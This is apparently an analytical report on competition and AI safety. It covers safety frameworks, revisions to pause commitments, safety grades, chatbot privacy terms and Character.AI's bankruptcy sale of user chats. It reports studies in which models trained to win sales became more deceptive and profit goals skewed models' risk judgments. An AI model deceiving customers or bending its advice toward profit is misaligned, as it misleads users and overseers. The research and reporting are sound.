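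The instructions never asked the models to play down risks, and they warned against missing serious problems as well as against raising trivial ones. In a follow-up with four of the models, an instruction to pursue both profit and safety shifted judgments almost as much as profit alone (6.4 points compared with 8.3, though the smaller figure just missed statistical significance). An instruction to pursue safety alone had no effect. The profit goal didn't change Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments, but it shifted those of o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini by more than 15 points. The study had a comparison group, which the race experiments lacked, but no competitor, so its results show how a profit goal affects advice even without a race.

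Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win customers in simulated markets and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Models may also be poor at backing down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis, and none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. A nuclear crisis is very different from a product launch, and Payne cautions that such simulations are useful only when researchers check them against what they know of human reasoning.

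### From a £2 prize to an AI company

Players in the human experiment could win a few pounds for about 20 minutes' work, and had two minutes for each decision. An AI company's choices involve billions of dollars and pass through lawyers, safety staff and a board. The experiment can't show whether larger stakes would make people more careful, because they have more to lose, or less careful, because the prize is bigger.

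Using ordinary people in place of leaders may be a smaller problem. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz revisit a review of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But chief executives may respond differently from politicians, and small experiments can miss real differences.

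The rules of the game matter more. A setback hurt only the winner, so the game left out harm to the public, which is the main reason to expect too little safety in a real race. It also left out customers, courts and regulators, who might make a company more careful. Players also saw every Unsafe move their rival made, whereas a company usually can't see that a rival has skipped a test. It can copy only what it suspects or what it observes, such as an early release or a weaker published policy.

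Longer role-playing games include more of these pressures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and some signed agreements to hold back research, then continued it in secret. However, the designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The findings are also the recollections of three people who ran it. Players readily thought of this kind of deception when the rules rewarded it, but we can't infer from the sessions how often real companies would practise it.

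## What AI companies have done with their safety commitments

AI companies rarely reveal how they decide whether to run another safety test. But many have published safety frameworks since 2023, and readers can compare successive versions to see when a company changed a promise and what reason it gave. The frameworks are weaker evidence of what companies do, because a company may continue its safety work after dropping a promise, or cut back without announcing it while the promise stays in place.

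### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic also committed to pause the development and release of more capable models if it couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place in time.

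Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a race to the top, in which other companies would adopt similar policies and governments would eventually write them into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how this can work through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because engineers can judge how careful a developer is better than its customers can. Competition for staff may therefore reward safety work that competition for customers does not.

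Other companies adopted similar policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies. Anthropic's example was only one reason companies adopted them. Leading developers also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such policies, though OpenAI had already published its own.

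Anthropic's policy, which was supposed to start a race to the top, also contained an early clause about competitors. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate.

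Other changes in October 2024 look more like learning from experience. Anthropic had promised to test its models fully every three months, and it extended the interval to six. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it had just finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company said the shorter interval had made its teams rush through tests instead of improving them. That reason would apply equally to a developer with no rivals, although the change also made the policy easier to follow.

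### Competitor clauses and shorter tests in 2025

A second competitor clause came with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated April 15. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI announced, it might adjust its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
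- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

If every developer followed these conditions, one careless company could lower the others' standards, but not all the way to its own. Those standards could still be very low, and OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met the conditions. Outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

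The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported, and so did another change that made it optional for OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Google DeepMind later added manipulation to the risks its framework covers, whereas a simple race to the bottom would have led it to follow OpenAI.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Financial Times had reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a computer can run in hours what used to take people weeks. But automation can't replace every slow test. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of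 biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results, which leaves the best evidence out of date.

Companies have also released some models before their safety documents, or without any. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. A company may have run the tests even if it hasn't published the document, but buyers can't find out when they most need to know, and a company that publishes late still gets the full advantage of releasing early.

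Anthropic's framework took full effect for the first time in May 2025, when the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, including programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from the many people who might get around its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic didn't mention competitors. But it made the argument just as the standard was about to become a burden, when a company would also look for a reason to relax it.

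### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a rewritten version 3.0. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No general commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Firm commitment | Firm commitment, whatever rivals do |
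| Security against theft by states | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Recommendation to the whole industry, plus Anthropic's own plans for security, monitoring and testing |
| Regular reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and the riskier internal ones |
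| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| A rival's better safeguard | No promise | A "significant effort" to match it, if the cost is similar |

Anthropic emphasised competition most when explaining why it dropped its commitment to pause. According to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what rivals might do, not matching a particular cut they had made, but that still meets the definition of a race to the bottom given at the start of this report.

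Anthropic gave other reasons as well. It had expected clear thresholds, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. It had expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And no company could meet the highest security standard alone. That standard is meant to stop the most capable states, and the research institute RAND describes it as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

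Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause had always made the old commitments conditional. They also valued the new reports, because no other leading company explained so systematically why it had gone ahead with a model, including models that only its own staff used.

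They still have substantial worries. A company that broke a pause commitment would face public outrage and perhaps regulators, but one that admitted to an unacceptable risk in a report and then justified the release would face much less trouble. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it has to submit the reports to independent reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Rivals that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might also copy what it removed without adopting the new reports.

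The change in Anthropic's starting point may matter more than the pause itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it begins with weaker safeguards for future models and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If every leading company followed the old policy, all of them could stay strict until one defected, whereas under the new policy they could all stay lax while each waited for the others to move, even if they would all have preferred to be strict.

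Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a convincing case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. The second also requires strong evidence of what competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. Promises between companies are therefore weaker when they can't see each other's safeguards, just as sales suffer when customers can't judge quality.

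Some observers lost trust in Anthropic after it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, expected this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He noted that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, but agreed that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression. Customers showed little sign of minding. The Pentagon dispute, which sent Claude to the top of the App Store, came to a head three days after the revision and may have obscured any reaction. Even so, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise and won a reputation for principle in the same week, which suggests that few customers follow safety frameworks.

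### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again twice in April 2026, then in May and July, and not always in the same direction. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could still pause even where the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it power over the choice of reviewers.

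Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support to develop weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. The model must now be able to replace scarce experts, which is harder, but the weapons need only be comparable to Covid-19. It is therefore hard to tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

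Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reduced internal access to unredacted Risk Reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. The change is a real loss because employees are among the few people who can notice that a test was too short, but a company with closely guarded models has good reasons to restrict such details. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its newest policy in early December.

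Anthropic has delivered much of what it promised in place of the pause. It published an initial risk report in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. By April it had started its planned research projects on security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system had met its goal of matching or beating all the outside hackers the company pays to find such weaknesses.

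### When models reached the thresholds

If-then commitments cost little until the "if" comes true. In the second half of 2026, it did at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cited early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's framework. OpenAI said it would secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' reasoning and do more alignment research. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI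 model to do so, and would need stronger safeguards.

OpenAI accepted a large running cost in the middle of intense competition, which counts against a simple race to the bottom, but it did so only after the breach. A company that tightens its safeguards after an accident is learning, but outsiders may have already suffered some of the harm. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework just as a model approached one of the limits, so a full comparison depends on what the new version requires.

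The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), and customers have no way to tell which account is correct.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, in documents for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company based this on the progress it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 of the policy requires security research, close internal monitoring, alignment tests and Risk Reports with outside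 review.

Anthropic declared that it had reached a threshold when it could have said the threshold was still ahead, and it did so after making the consequences of reaching it milder. This supports the claim that the old policy had discouraged honesty. But companies that sell shares can be sued for hiding important facts from investors, so the prospectus may explain Anthropic's candour better than the policy change does.

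On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

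Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The shares should have fallen if investors had expected the delay to lose the company much of its market. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have thought that Anthropic's lead was big enough to withstand a six-week delay. The company was also under pressure from critics. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety and others published a statement on the severe risks that Anthropic was taking on November 18, the day before its shares began trading, and the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. Whatever its motive, Anthropic delayed its next model when its pause commitment was no longer in force, and the commitment had never obviously caused a delay before then.

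### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most detailed comparison across companies is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. No company did better than a C+. The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the latest grades in two of the areas.

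| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

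The top four companies had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and the reviewers thought this had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. They urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse these changes. They also wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. They still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade after its revision.

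Four companies' overall grades fell and only Meta's rose. Changes to the index may explain part of this, since the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. The drop in xAI's grade coincided with its first failure to return the institute's questionnaire, which left the reviewers with less information.

The grades depend heavily on disclosure. The institute can't verify what companies report, and it acknowledges that a secretive company is hard to distinguish from a careless one. It couldn't assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they seldom disclose it.

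The grades also depend on the panel's outlook. David Krueger started a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, and Sneha Revanur runs a group that campaigns for regulation. The reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that thinks such a ban is unwise could score lower on that indicator even if it tests its models as much as its competitors do. A panel of business customers might have ranked the companies in a similar order, but it would probably have given higher grades.

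### Where standards rose

The same index contains evidence of improvement. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers. Meta published a more detailed framework and began paying people for finding flaws related to catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment, and the use of models inside the company.

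Safeguards against biological misuse have spread too. Anthropic reports that some other companies now use classifiers similar to its own. This fits poorly with the theory that developers neglect harm to outsiders. Possible reasons for adopting the classifiers include fear of a lawsuit or a new law, the wishes of staff, and low cost. Anthropic found that it could afford its ASL-3 safeguards on its own. A developer that has built a classifier can also add it to its next model with little delay.

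Rinehart argues more broadly that competition to release models has pushed companies towards alignment. Customers want an assistant that understands their requests and carries them out reliably, so a company that learns to control its models better will also sell more. There is some historical evidence for this, since training models on people's ratings of their answers made early chatbots pleasant to use, and that method came partly from alignment research. The argument also explains why a company might fund alignment research without any concern for the public.

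Rinehart's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. Customers may even reward deception. In El and Zou's simulated markets, training models to win sales also made them more deceptive. Commercial demand for reliable models also did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect better behaviour in everyday use, but weaker reason to expect thorough testing for catastrophes.

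### Signs of a race in the record

AI companies have copied both cuts and improvements to safety. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, OpenAI announced one six months later, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weaker pause pledges. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but both companies cited rivals' conduct as their reason. The same companies had earlier copied safety frameworks, and some later copied the classifiers. One company could sustain the improvements that spread even if its rivals did not adopt them, whereas the commitments that companies withdrew could have stopped a release.

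The three highest-ranked developers made the most conspicuous cuts when they all weakened their pause pledges. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken. A race could still explain this if the leaders feared that less careful companies would catch up, as Anthropic's policy describes. But the pattern fits equally well with companies promising too much in 2023 and correcting it later.

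The race-to-the-bottom account predicts that companies will weaken hidden protections before visible ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI shortened its safety tests and the public learned of it only from the press, which fits the prediction. Anthropic, however, publicly dropped its most famous promise and kept its existing safeguards. This is partly because the promise concerned future models, so dropping it brought no immediate savings and took away no protection that customers were using.

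The evidence for a race is strongest in which commitments the companies gave up. Anthropic removed or made conditional the ones most likely to delay a model: the pause, security against state attackers and the written safety case for AI that automates research. The reports and goals it added take a lot of work but needn't delay a release. It also promised to match a rival's better safeguard, but warned that it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's shorter reviews also saved time before release. The main exception is the six-week delay of November 2026, which came from a company near the front of the race.

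Anthropic's own policy is the best evidence that competition, rather than learning, explains the loss of the pause commitment. In version 3.0, the company promises to pause when it is ahead, which it would have no reason to do if it had learned that pauses were useless. Learning is a better explanation for the vaguer thresholds, because ambiguous test results would be just as much of a problem for a company with no rivals. It may also partly explain why OpenAI's reviews are shorter, to the extent that automated tests find the same problems sooner.

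Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy hoping that governments would be coordinating the most expensive safeguards by the time models needed them. By 2026 governments were not doing so, which made the competitive problem harder to escape. Williams and Freund accept that explanation but argue that if competition prevents any developer from being careful alone, Anthropic should be campaigning for stronger regulation more actively than it was when it revised the policy.

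## What has happened to privacy and other user protections

The commitments that AI companies weakened mostly protected the public, including people who didn't use their models. A company that weakens a user protection, such as the privacy of conversations, risks losing customers, but only if they notice and care enough to leave.

### The cost of checking

*Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) argued that web privacy was a market for lemons because visitors couldn't tell which sites would sell their personal information. A site could promise good conduct in a privacy policy, but visitors had to spend time reading and interpreting it. The paper therefore modelled users who decide whether checking is worth the trouble.

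To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a service is worth 10 to a user, checking costs the user 2, and selling the user's data does 30 of harm. The company earns 10 from each customer, spends 1 on protecting data and could sell the data for 4. A user who checks and finds that the company sells data goes elsewhere.

| | Company protects data | Company sells data |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | User 8, company 9 | User −2, company 0 |
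| User doesn't check | User 10, company 9 | User −20, company 14 |

If every company protects data, users have no reason to check. Once nobody checks, companies earn more by selling data, so they stop protecting it. Users then start checking, companies reform, and the cycle repeats. Vila and colleagues thought the web had already gone through part of this cycle. Abuses in the late 1990s made people pay attention, many sites posted privacy policies, and a 2002 survey found that practices had improved.

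The model also has a balance point, where neither users nor companies gain by changing what they do. With these numbers, 36% of users check and 10% of companies sell data. In general, the share of companies that sell data is

T/(V − B),

where T is the cost of checking, V is the harm from a sale and B is the value of the service. Doubling the cost of checking therefore doubles the share of companies that sell. Companies can influence that cost, as the researchers pointed out, because a standard format makes policies easier to read and obscure language makes them harder.

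If users value the service more than their privacy, they keep using it whatever the company does with their data. In that case, nobody checks how companies handle the data, and every company sells it. Many people who find a chatbot useful may be in this position.

Chatbots are also harder to check than the model assumes. Users can't see whether a company keeps its promises, and it can change its policy after they have confided in its chatbot. Distrust lowers the price of used cars, but many people use chatbots for free, so their distrust can only make them use the chatbot less or tell it less.

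Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani (2018), in *Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies*, add that companies know how few people read their policies and therefore have no incentive to declare what they really do with personal data. A policy then becomes a poor sign of quality, even for someone who reads it.

### What people say and what they do

Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, compared people's stated views on privacy with their behaviour. They built an experiment into an MIT project that gave students Bitcoin and a choice of digital wallets. Students who said they cared about privacy still gave up their friends' email addresses in return for pizza. Students were also less likely to choose a private option if finding it took slightly more effort. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy made them less likely to avoid surveillance.

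Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy". The published version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), emphasises how much people's choices depended on the way the options were presented. The researchers listed the wallets' features in random order, and someone with firm preferences would not choose differently because of the order or an irrelevant reassurance. This makes it harder to conclude that people don't value privacy much and are therefore well served by a company that gives them a better service in exchange for their data.

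Under either explanation, a company that protects privacy unusually well can expect only a small reward, and it may get much of the same benefit for free by adding a reassuring sentence. But students choosing a Bitcoin wallet may have had less to hide than people who discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot, so their choices may not predict how chatbot users would behave.

### Six companies' terms

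*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compared the privacy terms of six American companies whose chatbots had, by some estimates, nearly 90% of the national market. The researchers had to read 28 documents, including at least six for OpenAI, and often found important practices only in a secondary policy or a help page. Companies usually email customers about a major change to the main policy but not about changes to the other documents. In the earlier model, this means T is high.

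The table shows the terms for ordinary consumers as of May 2025, except that Anthropic's include a change it announced that August.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | None stated | No fixed limit | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days after opting out | Not allowed, but no age check |
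| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Allowed, trains only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit | Allowed, probably trains |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Limited | Allowed, doesn't train |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit for at least some chats | Allowed, probably trains |

The default matters more than the option to opt out because most people never change it. OpenAI labelled its opt-out setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues considered an attempt to make people feel guilty about opting out.

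Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Other companies may do this without disclosing it, but then they get no credit for it from their customers. Removing these details still leaves a risk, because a long conversation about someone's illness or family may identify them without a name.

### Why Anthropic started training on chats

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its models only on the chats of consumers who had explicitly agreed to it. Under its new terms, it trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. It was the last of the six companies to make this the default.

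The change fits a race to the bottom, since the other five did not adopt Anthropic's stricter rule and Anthropic then adopted theirs. But this is one change by one company, and Anthropic didn't blame competitors when it announced the change. It said the chats would improve its models' skills and its detection of misuse.

All six companies also needed more text. King and colleagues explain that developers had already collected about as much English from the web as they could and had begun paying publishers for more. In the example above, if data became worth 10 to companies instead of 4, selling it would be profitable until 55% of users were checking, up from 36%. A company with no rivals would also want more text to improve its model, but competition adds to that need because a better model takes customers from other companies, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

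AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default, and OpenAI does so only if the customer opts in. The companies face the same rivals as they do in the consumer market, and they would presumably find a law firm's or a manufacturer's documents valuable for training. But business customers have lawyers who read the terms, can demand a right to audit and can take a large contract elsewhere. They also pay more, which helps make up for the lost training data. So competition can produce strong privacy terms when buyers can compare them and bargain.

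Some protections for consumers have spread too. OpenAI and Google both offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training. OpenAI deletes these chats after 30 days and Google after three. A company gives up little by offering them, since they protect only people who remember to choose them.

Some companies outside the six protect privacy more strongly. Apple doesn't train its models on users' data, and Proton keeps no record of conversations. Tinfoil runs models inside protected hardware, which makes it easier for customers to check that their conversations stay private instead of having to trust the company. People can also run an open model on their own computer, so that no company receives their conversations.

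Customers can discipline even a large company when a failure is easy to see. OpenAI, the chatbot company with the most users, let search engines list conversations that users had chosen to share, and it removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared chats searchable, though without the user's name. Amazon has fewer chatbot users, and its practice apparently went almost unnoticed.

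### Advertising

In December 2025, Meta began using what people tell its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In most countries, people who use the assistant can't opt out, although Meta said it would exclude sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matches ads to the subject of a conversation but says it doesn't show conversations to advertisers. Its more expensive plans remained ad-free, so privacy and an uncluttered service came to depend partly on what a customer pays.

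The order of these changes doesn't suggest that one company was copying another. Meta has always earned most of its money from advertising, and it extended that business to a new source of data. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid it nothing. Both wanted revenue, and either might have made the same choice without the other.

Around the time of its Super Bowl campaign, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Six months earlier, it had given up its stricter rule on training models on users' conversations. The two decisions fit the theory of hidden quality, because every user can see an advertisement but few know whether a company has trained on their conversations. The promise also cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Claude had far fewer free users to support.

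### Character.AI

Character.AI, an app on which people create and talk to artificial characters, is the clearest example of what can happen to users when a company fails. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and by 2023 it was worth $1 billion. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app. One was the family of a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled multiple such lawsuits in 2026.

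In October 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended conversations for users under 18, and over the following months it ended them. The company called its measures "more conservative than our peers", as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Contrary to a simple race to the bottom, the company raised its standard while it was losing money and had lenient rivals. But it did so after families had sued and regulators had started asking questions, and teenagers could still move to a less careful app.

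The restrictions did not obviously ruin the business. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) draws on a sworn declaration by the chief executive. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025, and its monthly income from them rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. Active users averaged two hours a day on the app, which made it attractive to advertisers.

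Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which repeats figures from the news site 404 Media. That is about $7 million a month, more than the company's total revenue in its best month. It had already moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting openly available models instead of building its own.

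Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed its costs, the lawsuits and regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The case therefore doesn't show that protecting children bankrupts a company, or that customers drive a company into bankruptcy for failing to do so.

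### The sale of the chats

A company has a reason to protect its reputation only if it expects to keep selling. In the privacy game, the 10 it would earn from each future customer falls to 0 if it expects no future customers. Protecting data then costs the company 1, while selling the data earns it 4 if users don't check and loses it nothing if they do. Checking therefore no longer deters the company from selling the data, which is one of the few things it can still sell.

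When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts. Users who did so promptly could presumably have kept their chats out of the sale. But Rijo reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026) that the company argued its current and past users were not creditors, so it planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. Former users were the least likely to see these notices. The MIT experiment suggests that many people who did see one would not have taken the small step of deleting their accounts.

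The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened in October. Their filing described a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The attorneys general set nine conditions for a sale. The draft contract that Character.AI filed in early November included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

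On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app and its data. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

In the signed contract, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed, as Rijo explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without new consent from users and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

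In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's user data. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some conversations concerned self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users. The states argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell this information and that bankruptcy did not release it from the promise.

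They also complained that bidders knew more than the court. The company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). So a buyer of the company could inspect some aspects of its quality that users had never been able to see. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

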